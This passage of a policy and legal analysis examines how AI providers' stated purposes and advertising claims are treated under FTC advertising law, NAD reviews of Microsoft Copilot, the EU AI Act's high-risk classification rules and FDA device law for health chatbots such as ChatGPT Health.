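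A separate term requires Workado to keep its test data and methods, its reasons for choosing them, and a record of how it kept training texts out of the test. Workado must also keep any explanation of why the test data suit the "expected use cases". This is the closest the order comes to requiring a purpose statement, because such an explanation has to say what the expected uses are. However, the explanation goes into the company's files, where customers can't read it.

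Workado also has to email its subscribers a message written by the FTC. In it, the company says that it claimed 98% accuracy and that "The FTC says we didn't have proof". It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool as a guide to improve their writing, a much more modest purpose than the advertised one.

Other terms let the FTC check whether Workado complies. Workado must give its managers a copy of the order and file compliance reports for several years. It must keep its advertisements, any complaints, and any test results that cast doubt on its claims, and hand over records within ten days if the FTC asks. FTC staff may pose as customers. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation.

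The order requires no fine, refunds or independent testing. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked for the testing, but the FTC replied that the ban on unsupported claims and the requirement to keep evidence were enough.

The FTC's May 2025 summary of the draft order describes a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, though one of its definitions still refers to a provision called "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its tools' efficacy on its website, but the agency declined. This is a pity, because a public statement would have let customers notice that the evidence came from academic abstracts.

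The Workado case is the clearest example so far of enforcement against overclaiming. The FTC compared an advertisement with test results and placed the company under a 20-year order. But the advertisements ran until about June 2024, and the FTC didn't announce the settlement until April 2025, so the order mainly stops Workado from making similar claims again.

### The FTC's policy in late 2026

The Workado case came during a change of policy. In autumn 2024, under President Biden, the FTC had begun Operation AI Comply, a series of cases against deceptive AI marketing. Meuti writes in *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration* that the agency kept bringing such cases after President Trump took office. But according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the White House used its AI Action Plan in July 2025 to tell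 the FTC to review its AI investigations and existing orders and, where appropriate, seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners approved the Workado order the following month, so they evidently didn't consider asking for evidence an undue burden.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 1 July 2026, addresses a different kind of deception. It warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) traces the proposal to an executive order directing the agency to address such state laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal would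 extend the law of deception from claims about products to the design of models.

The proposal would give purpose statements a new use. The FTC suggests that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully describing its model's aims, if it meets certain conditions. A developer that had published an accurate purpose statement might then have a partial defence.

Critics want the FTC to drop the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the agency should focus on protecting consumers. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

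Companies must still have evidence for the claims they advertise. A company that advertises an invented accuracy figure in December 2026 is breaking the same law as Workado. How often the FTC will act is harder to predict, because its newest proposal concerns what models are designed to do rather than exaggerated claims about their abilities.

### An advertising watchdog examines Copilot

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the American advertising industry set up in 1971, also reviews national advertising, either when someone complains or on its own initiative. Unlike the FTC, it recommends changes instead of ordering them. Its 2025 annual report describes growing attention to AI, according to Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims*.

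In May 2025 the division finished a review of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for businesses that works inside programs such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The division had chosen the case itself as part of its routine monitoring.

The National Advertising Division accepted Microsoft's claims that Copilot could summarise documents and draft new text, which Microsoft had demonstrated. It was concerned, however, that the advertisements implied there were no limits on the files Copilot could handle. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for a summary and 3,000 for a rewrite, but the advertisements didn't link to them. The division let the claims stand after Microsoft provided usage records showing that very few people hit the limits. This seems reasonable, and it shows that a developer can use such records to decide which limits most need a prominent warning.

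The division was more critical of the advertising for Business Chat, a chatbot that could search a company's files. Microsoft used the name Copilot for this as well as for the assistants inside Word and PowerPoint, and it advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". But Business Chat could only produce text, so someone who wanted a Word document or slides had to copy the answer into the other program. The division concluded that buyers would not necessarily understand the difference between Business Chat and the other assistants, and it recommended that Microsoft state the limits clearly. It based this on its own reading of the advertisements, and the limited customer feedback that Microsoft supplied showed no sign of such confusion.

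The division also objected to Microsoft's advertised claim that the share of users who say Copilot makes them more productive rises from 67% at six weeks to 70% at ten weeks and 75% after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated how far they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits. Nobody had measured the users' actual productivity. Although the advertisement included the word "say", the division said the precise percentages and time periods still made the claim sound like a measurement. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

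Those percentages could also have risen without anyone changing their opinion. If the three groups contained different people, those who found Copilot useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week.

Microsoft removed several bolder claims during the review, including that people finished everyday tasks 29% faster and that a business could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. It told the division that it removed them in the ordinary course of business. The division never ruled on these claims, so the case doesn't show whether they were true. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but promised to follow the recommendations.

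Microsoft had also argued that customers could ask questions during a sales process that typically lasts about nine months. The division answered that later explanations cannot correct an advertisement that misled someone into starting the process. By the same reasoning, an accurate model card would not excuse a misleading advertisement.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Five months after that decision, Microsoft introduced new terms for the consumer version of Copilot, effective 24 October 2025. They included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft (2025) also told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk.

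Many people who noticed the sentence in spring 2026 mocked Microsoft for selling Copilot for serious work while describing it in the small print as a toy. The joke was partly unfair, because the terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, unless a particular app or service stated otherwise. They covered the Copilot apps and websites for individuals, conversations with Copilot inside other Microsoft or third-party products, and any other Copilot-branded service that linked to them. They also limited consumers to personal use.

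But few people are likely to know which Copilot they are using, and even for the consumer version the sentence was hard to believe. The same terms covered buying products through Copilot and having it carry out tasks for the user. They also advised people to check Copilot's information before they "make decisions or act", which makes little sense if people should use it only for fun.

In April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called the sentence "legacy language" from when Copilot launched as a search companion in Bing, and the company promised to change it in the next update. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* and Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* both carry the statement.

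This explanation is only partly convincing. ITPro found that terms going back to 2023 had described the services as "for entertainment purposes", so the idea was old. But the exact sentence was new in October 2025, when Microsoft announced that it had rewritten and reorganised the terms to make them clearer. So Microsoft had revised the old wording and added "only" in the same update that introduced the terms on shopping.

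Other developers' terms contain similar warnings without the odd statement of purpose. OpenAI and xAI tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as professional advice, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be inaccurate. These warnings are vague, but they don't contradict what the companies sell.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. The latest publicly documented version of the Copilot terms dates from October 2025. Microsoft revised the general agreement for its consumer services, effective 30 September 2026, and the listed changes include new wording on automatic updates and the removal of the old Cortana assistant (Microsoft, 2026).

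Microsoft's other documentation now describes uses beyond entertainment. On 18 August 2026, it published a transparency note, a document similar to a system card, for people who use Copilot with a personal account. Microsoft (2026) lists research, studying, shopping, analysing files and creative writing among the intended uses. It also includes Cowork, a feature that can create documents, send emails and schedule meetings, with the user approving sensitive actions. The note introduces Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work". If the October 2025 terms still apply, Microsoft provides Copilot only for entertainment even though it intends people to use it for work.

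The note improves on the terms by warning that Copilot can invent plausible falsehoods, works best in English and is no substitute for professional help. But it defines good performance as the application working "as users expect", on the grounds that two people may disagree about whether an answer is useful. That reasoning applies to a poem, but not to a meeting that Copilot schedules for the wrong day. The definition also lets Microsoft's advertisements set the standard, since they shape what users expect.

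### Two faults that need different remedies

Workado claimed more than its evidence supported, while Microsoft's terms stated a narrower purpose for Copilot than its marketing did. Neither company's statements matched its product, but fixing one problem would do little to fix the other.

Workado could have solved its problem by testing the detector on marketing copy and advertising the result. More testing wouldn't have helped Microsoft, because summarising contracts isn't entertainment, however well Copilot does it. Microsoft had to rewrite the sentence about entertainment or stop promoting Copilot for practical tasks.

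The law also handles overclaiming more easily than it handles disclaimers that understate a product's purpose. An advertiser must have evidence for "98% accurate", and Workado had no evidence that supported the claim. Nobody needs evidence to say that a chatbot might be wrong, so regulators can make little use of the duty of substantiation against such a disclaimer. The better objection is that the disclaimer contradicts the marketing. The National Advertising Division requires disclosures to be prominent and consistent with an advertisement's main message, and the European Commission likewise considers that a disclaimer cannot undo marketing.

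Workado's advertisement was more likely to lead to mistaken use, because a teacher who believed it had a reason to trust the detector. There is no sign that the Copilot terms made anyone use it less or more carefully. They probably had more effect on who paid for mistakes, since Microsoft made no promises about how Copilot would perform and asked users to cover claims arising from their use of it. These terms resemble the escape clause that Gebru, Hanna and colleagues objected to in the draft AI Act.

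A blanket disclaimer, like the model-card warnings that fit every language model, can't help users decide which answers to check. Microsoft could help them more by adding error rates to the list of tasks in its August 2026 note.

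## The EU AI Act: classifying general-purpose systems by intended purpose

The EU's AI Act counts a company's advertising as evidence of what its AI system is for, so Microsoft's sentence about entertainment would not by itself settle Copilot's purpose. A system's purpose has larger consequences under the Act than in American advertising law. If the intended purpose includes screening job applicants, for example, the provider must meet a long list of duties before selling the system.

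### How a stated purpose leads to legal duties

Article 3(12) of the Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence of that intent is what the provider writes in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials, and statements" and in the technical documentation.

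Under Article 6, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is "high-risk". Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. The rest have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

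Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make sure that people can oversee the system. It must also test the system against measures that suit the intended purpose. For most Annex III uses, the provider then certifies the system without an outside inspector. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A deployer, such as an employer that buys the system, has lighter duties, which include following the provider's instructions.

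A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it only does a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. A system can't be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their abilities, behaviour or other characteristics. Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't get the exemption merely by requiring a person to review the output.

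Under Article 25(1)(c), a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. The original provider normally has to help by handing over information, but Article 25(2) removes this duty if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption gives providers a reason to write exclusions.

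### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on these models during negotiations, according to the Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). The Council's 2022 draft would have applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, subject to the escape clause that Gebru, Hanna and colleagues criticised. ChatGPT's release that November made the question of how to regulate these systems much more urgent.

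Large developers wanted the duties to fall on the companies that used their models in risky ways. In June 2023, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while accepting that customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Late in the negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments also opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

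The final Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems according to the risks of their uses. All developers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A chatbot or office assistant built on a general-purpose model is a system, so its provider must separately work out whether the system's purpose is high-risk.

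### What a model's documentation must include

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give related information to companies that build on the model. Annexes to the Act set out the contents. Both versions must include:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of AI system it can go into
- any acceptable-use policy that applies to it
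- its release date, licence and methods of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, turns these requirements into a form. Under "intended uses", a developer can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts beyond those the law already forbids. The form's examples of intended uses include translation, which a developer could test, and the much vaguer productivity enhancement. The developer must also supply its acceptable-use policy or state that it has none.

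A developer can therefore complete the form without making a useful purpose statement. It could list only prohibitions, or list abilities in the way CNIL accepts for training data. The ordinary requirements also don't include an error rate for each task, so a company building a legal research service could learn that a model is intended for "question answering" without learning how often it invents cases.

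The form is also of little use to the public. Developers that follow the code give the documentation to regulators and to the businesses that build on their models, but the code only encourages them to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so a business that downloads an exempt model may have only its model card to rely on.

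Following the code has less legal force than following an official EU technical standard, because only developers who follow a standard are presumed to have complied with the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

Article 53 doesn't specify whether a general-purpose system is high-risk when its provider advertises it for everything. The Commission addressed this in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national regulators will probably rely on the final version, so its wording matters to companies.

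Paragraphs 10 to 14 deal with intended purpose. The Commission distinguishes it in paragraph 10 from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the intended use and the system's functions unambiguously. Providers who intend a system for several settings should describe them well enough to show whether any is high-risk.

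Paragraph 12 caused most of the argument. It covers providers whose documents present a system as "broadly applicable" and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. The documents it would examine include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) doesn't name.

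Under paragraph 12, a provider also can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its examples or marketing promote them. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials.

Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself and national market-surveillance authorities supervise it. Paragraph 14 is a reminder that anyone else may become a provider under Article 25. This can happen if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

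*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless their providers clearly exclude them. It also notes that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for human resources and recruitment. A sentence in those providers' terms excluding such uses may not be enough to overcome the presumption.

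### One office assistant, three sets of documents

Suppose a company sells an office assistant called Deskmate, built on another developer's language model. A hotel with 60 employees uploads 200 CVs and asks Deskmate for the ten best applicants.

Not everything an assistant does in recruitment is high-risk. The European Commission gives detailed examples in the part of its draft on Annex III.

| What a system is intended to do | How the draft treats it |
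|---|---|
| Score or rank applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Find candidates on professional websites and make a shortlist | High-risk |
| Decide what qualifications a job needs and write the description | High-risk |
| Write a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Put information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt |
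| Help applicants tailor their own CVs | Outside the recruitment category |

The hotel's request is clearly in the first row. A manager will look at the list and can overrule it, but that makes no difference because the ranking still influences who gets an interview. Deskmate's own classification, however, depends on what its maker wrote.

In the first version, Deskmate's website carries this description, and none of the company's other documents mentions any limits:

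> Deskmate takes care of any task at work, so your team can get on with the rest.

Ranking applicants is a task at work, Deskmate can do it, and anyone selling office software could expect a customer to try it. Under paragraph 12, Deskmate's intended purpose therefore includes recruitment, so the system is high-risk and the hotel is an ordinary deployer. Deskmate's maker should have tested it for this use before selling it, including for bias against particular groups.

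In the second version, the lawyers have added a clause to the terms of service:

> Customer shall not use Deskmate for any high-risk purpose under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Meanwhile, the website has a story about a customer who "went from 400 applications to a shortlist before lunch". The company is promoting the use that its terms forbid, so the Act classifies Deskmate the same way as in the first version. The clause might still help the company in a contract dispute with the hotel.

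In the third version, the company has removed the story and put the same notice on its sales page, in the manual and in the terms:

> Deskmate drafts documents, summarises meetings and manages calendars. Do not use it to score, rank or shortlist job applicants. We have not tested it for this, and it will decline if you ask.

Deskmate is now probably not high-risk, at least for recruitment. If the hotel gets around the refusal by asking for "a summary of each applicant, strongest first", it may have modified the system's purpose under Article 25(1)(c). The hotel would then have the legal duties of an AI provider.

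A common case in practice probably falls between the second and third versions. Suppose Deskmate's advertisements promise help with "any task" but never mention hiring, and only the terms exclude it. The company hasn't specifically promoted the system for recruitment, but it hasn't consistently excluded that use either. Paragraph 12 seems to make this system high-risk, though a company could reasonably want an example that covers this case.

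The software might rank the 200 applicants identically in all three versions, but the documents determine who has to test it, and in the third version possibly nobody has to.

### Purpose or capability

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, objects to paragraph 12. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. According to BSA, if the Commission counts a use as intended whenever a provider fails to block it, classification will depend on what a system can do rather than what it is intended for, and nearly all general-purpose systems will be high-risk.

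In *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, Borak (2026) reported similar complaints from other business groups when the consultation closed in July.

BSA overstates what the Commission asks of providers in paragraph 12. They need to describe limits consistently, which is much easier than preventing every forbidden use. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission also rejects classifying systems by capability alone. Software for evaluating business tenders isn't high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person, as long as it evaluates the offer and not the person.

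But the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" fit badly with the Act, which uses foreseeability to define misuse. The Commission has just told readers to keep misuse separate from intended purpose. A regulator could take the phrase to mean that a use is intended because people were likely to try it. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence.

Deleting the disputed sentence might not help BSA much, however, because the previous sentence would still make a system high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable and excluded nothing. The disputed sentence may even protect some providers, because it directs attention to what the system can do. Without it, a regulator could more easily argue that a text-only assistant advertised for "any task" was intended to identify faces. The Commission would do better to state that foreseeability can help interpret vague marketing but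 can't establish an intended purpose by itself.

A better textual argument against paragraph 12 is that Article 3(12) refers to a *specific* context of use. "Any task at work" doesn't specify recruitment, so arguably the provider has named no high-risk purpose. I don't find this convincing for Deskmate, because a promise to do any task at work naturally includes the work of a personnel department. It is more persuasive for a chatbot whose maker describes it only as "a helpful assistant".

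BSA also relies on Article 25. Its formal response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use has modified the system's purpose and so becomes responsible. This argument works for the third version of Deskmate. In the first and second, the hotel used the product for something its maker had advertised, so it's hard to see what the hotel modified. BSA assumes that recruitment was never part of the purpose, which is the point in dispute.

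OpenAI's 2022 argument about GPT-3 has the same weakness when a company applies it to a finished product. A model on its own may have no particular use, but a company that sells an assistant to employers has chosen a market and told customers what they can use the assistant for.

The wording of Article 25(1)(c) supports a position between the two. It applies to a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so the legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk category. Recital 85, an introductory note to the Act, adds that such systems may be high-risk "by themselves". Paragraph 12 allows for both kinds of system as long as regulators accept genuine exclusions. If regulators required providers to block every forbidden use, almost no general-purpose system would stay outside the high-risk category, and BSA would be right.

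The Commission's main rule therefore fits Article 3(12) better than BSA's alternative does. BSA would let a provider avoid the high-risk category by presenting its system as general-purpose and "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk uses. That wording wouldn't prohibit the hotel's use, and a provider can expect people to use a system for purposes it wasn't specifically designed for.

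BSA has a stronger case about components. Under paragraph 75, the Commission would assess several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Paragraph 90 also removes the exemption for minor tasks from any system in such a combination. Suppose a small firm sells software that copies information from CVs into a database, and a customer later connects it to a ranking tool. The small firm could have made part of a high-risk system without knowing it. Article 25 would more naturally place the duties on whoever combined the tools, and the Commission should make this explicit.

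### Civil-society responses

Some commentators defended paragraph 12. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum who represents the Portuguese technology cooperative coop.tech, argues that the industry has attacked a rule the Commission didn't write. The Forum has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. abeldantas says providers can honestly either comply with the high-risk rules, for the whole system or for its high-risk parts, or sell a version that excludes high-risk uses.

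The post cites ChatGPT's trained refusal to explain how to make bombs as evidence that fencing off is possible. This shows that developers can restrict a general-purpose model, but it makes the job sound easier than it is. Such refusals sometimes fail, and recruitment is harder to recognise than bomb-making. A request to summarise 200 people's work histories could come from a recruiter or from someone writing a company newsletter.

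Other groups want the Commission to be clearer about who is responsible. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation. CDT Europe notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider didn't intend this, and asks the Commission to specify when a deployer becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose. The hotel manager needs to know this too, because Article 25 refers to modifying the purpose, and it isn't obvious whether one afternoon of unusual prompts modifies it or just breaches the instructions.

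CDT Europe also warns that some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. People may simply accept what the software recommends, particularly when it has reduced 200 applications to ten.

Elections raise the same problem as recruitment. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, if voters are directly exposed to the output. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the draft's explanation that a system must be directed at influencing votes, not just incidentally capable of it. A tool that matches people with parties is therefore high-risk, while a general recommender system that sometimes shows political content isn't.

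For general-purpose chatbots, though, the Commission looks at behaviour as well as documents. EPD quotes an exclusion for chatbots with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as one that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice, or one that gives only neutral information, such as where to vote and how to register. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool. It calls this rule "somewhat buried" in the draft and asks the Commission to state which safeguards are enough.

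This is the best support for BSA's reading, because a provider that has to install safeguards must do more than describe its product accurately. The requirement may still be a good rule, since someone asking a chatbot how to vote will see a refusal but probably hasn't read the exclusion in the terms of service. But the Commission should explain why elections require working safeguards when paragraph 12 seems to accept consistent documents for everything else.

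### Honest narrowing or defensive disclaimers

If regulators follow paragraph 12 of the draft, a company can no longer advertise a system for recruitment and avoid the duties that apply to that use by forbidding it in the terms. It has to change its advertising or accept the duties. Under Article 3(12), a purpose statement can therefore limit marketing as well as determine testing, and companies may lose sales if they narrow the stated purpose.

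Requiring concrete limits should also make them easier to understand. A hotel manager would understand "do not use it to score, rank or shortlist job applicants" but not "no high-risk purposes under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689". A provider could still copy all the uses in Annex III into every document, and many users would skip the list, but the provider's sales department would have a reason to object to excluding them all.

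However, a company that honestly sells a recruitment tool has to meet all the high-risk duties, while a general-purpose competitor can avoid them by excluding recruitment. If customers use the competitor's product for recruitment anyway, the competitor may get the business, with lower costs because it skipped the testing. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse is part of the Act's risk management requirements for high-risk systems, so it no longer applies once a provider has successfully excluded recruitment, even though recruitment is the misuse the provider could most easily foresee.

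The Commission could fix much of this by making an exclusion depend on what the provider does after launch. The draft requires providers to assess the intended use before they put a system on the market, but it doesn't cover what happens if a provider later finds that thousands of employers are using it to rank applicants. Companies that host their own assistants can see this in their usage records. A provider that sees widespread recruitment use should have to block it, warn the customers concerned or start meeting the high-risk duties.

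Refusals would help distinguish sincere exclusions from defensive ones. A company that doesn't want its assistant to rank applicants can train it to decline and offer to schedule the interviews instead. This will fail sometimes, but it takes the company some effort and directly affects the user. If a company writes the exclusion into every document but doesn't train the assistant to decline, the exclusion is probably there for legal protection.

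### Dates

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. A set of EU amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026.

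Part of the reason was that the EU wasn't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that delay helped speed up the amendments. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the amendments delayed the rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for regulated products.

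As far as public information shows, the guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change. The consultation closed on 23 July, and EPD expects the Commission to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The Act's high-risk rules also generally exempt systems placed on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The draft gives the original date of 2 August 2026, and BSA has asked the Commission to move it to 2 December 2027 to match the postponement. If the Commission agrees, an office assistant first sold in 2027 could stay outside the rules until a significant redesign, even if its maker had advertised it for ranking job applicants from the start.

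## Health chatbots: intended use under US device law and tests against it

American law sorted medical products by intended use long before the EU applied the idea to AI. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An app that displays a pulse can therefore be a medical device or a fitness tool, depending on its intended purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and, based on their risk, may require makers to notify it before selling them, meet manufacturing standards and report problems afterwards. The FDA can stop a company from selling an unauthorised device, whereas HTI-1, the rule on hospital software, only made vendors disclose their test results.

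### What counts as evidence of intent

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a product's intended use depends on the maker's "objective intent", so a disclaimer alone doesn't settle it. Regulators can look for this intent in labels, advertisements and anything the company's representatives say or write, as well as in the product's design and how the company distributes it. They may also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised.

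The rule has an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. If doctors use such a device for a new purpose, the maker's knowledge of it doesn't by itself make that purpose an intended one. A consumer chatbot that is neither authorised nor exempted can't rely on this exception.

On paper, US device law goes further than the EU's AI Act, under which intent depends on what the provider writes, not on what the provider later learns about its users.

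### What the FDA exempts

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk products that do mention disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains how the two groups differ. Small changes in wording can move an app from one category to another.

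| What the maker says its low-risk app does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep trends | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy |

The new guidance is more permissive than the FDA's earlier position. In 2025 the agency warned WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, that estimating blood pressure was inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. A product like this may now count as a wellness product if its maker avoids claims about disease and clinical accuracy (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

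The guidance also bars such a product from calling a reading abnormal or naming a condition, though it may suggest that seeing a health professional could help. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure would have more reason to see a doctor if the app explained what was wrong, but a maker that adds the explanation may lose its exemption.

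Congress made a separate exclusion for software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes its four conditions. The software must:

- not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body or from laboratory tests
- display or analyse medical information
- make recommendations to a health professional
- let that professional check the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software

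A chatbot for patients does not meet the third condition. The FDA's other policies still apply to it, and under some of them the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published its wellness guidance. Users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask questions about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It presented the new product as a way to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance.

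These purposes are specific enough to test, which is more than most such statements offer. OpenAI also stated that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* quotes similar fine print. The disclaimer closely follows the legal definition of a device, which suggests OpenAI wrote it at least partly with regulators in mind.

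The product is hard to use for its listed purposes without coming close to the excluded ones. If a woman uploads a blood test showing low iron and asks why she is always tired, an answer that connects the two explains a test result but also suggests a diagnosis. OpenAI's promotion made the boundary even less clear. According to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*, OpenAI's marketing showed people asking for ways to relieve symptoms. The launch post promised help with patterns over time, "not just moments of illness", so OpenAI evidently expected people to use the product when they were ill too.

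In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device despite its disclaimer. They expect people to use it to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a worrying mark on the skin. They argue that if OpenAI hasn't designed the product to prevent this use, the lack of restrictions is evidence that OpenAI intends it.

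That last step is weak, because a medical encyclopaedia doesn't stop readers from diagnosing themselves either. The advertising is better evidence, since relieving symptoms arguably mitigates disease. OpenAI's knowledge of how people use the product could also count as evidence. But the 230 million figure includes questions about diet and exercise, so a regulator would need to know how many people were asking what was wrong with them, which OpenAI could probably find out from its usage records.

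The FDA has shown little interest in this argument. *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI products and leaves questions about generative AI open. In May 2026, Martin and Peile wrote that the agency was leaving health chatbots unregulated. The agency has also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), with comments due by 19 October.

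Supporters of light regulation point to the benefits of medical AI. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) quotes an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5% to 10% of American health spending. The estimate covers AI throughout health care, so it is weak evidence about chatbots for patients. But a person who can't afford an appointment may be better off with a chatbot than with nothing, so a rule that removed the chatbot could leave that person worse off.

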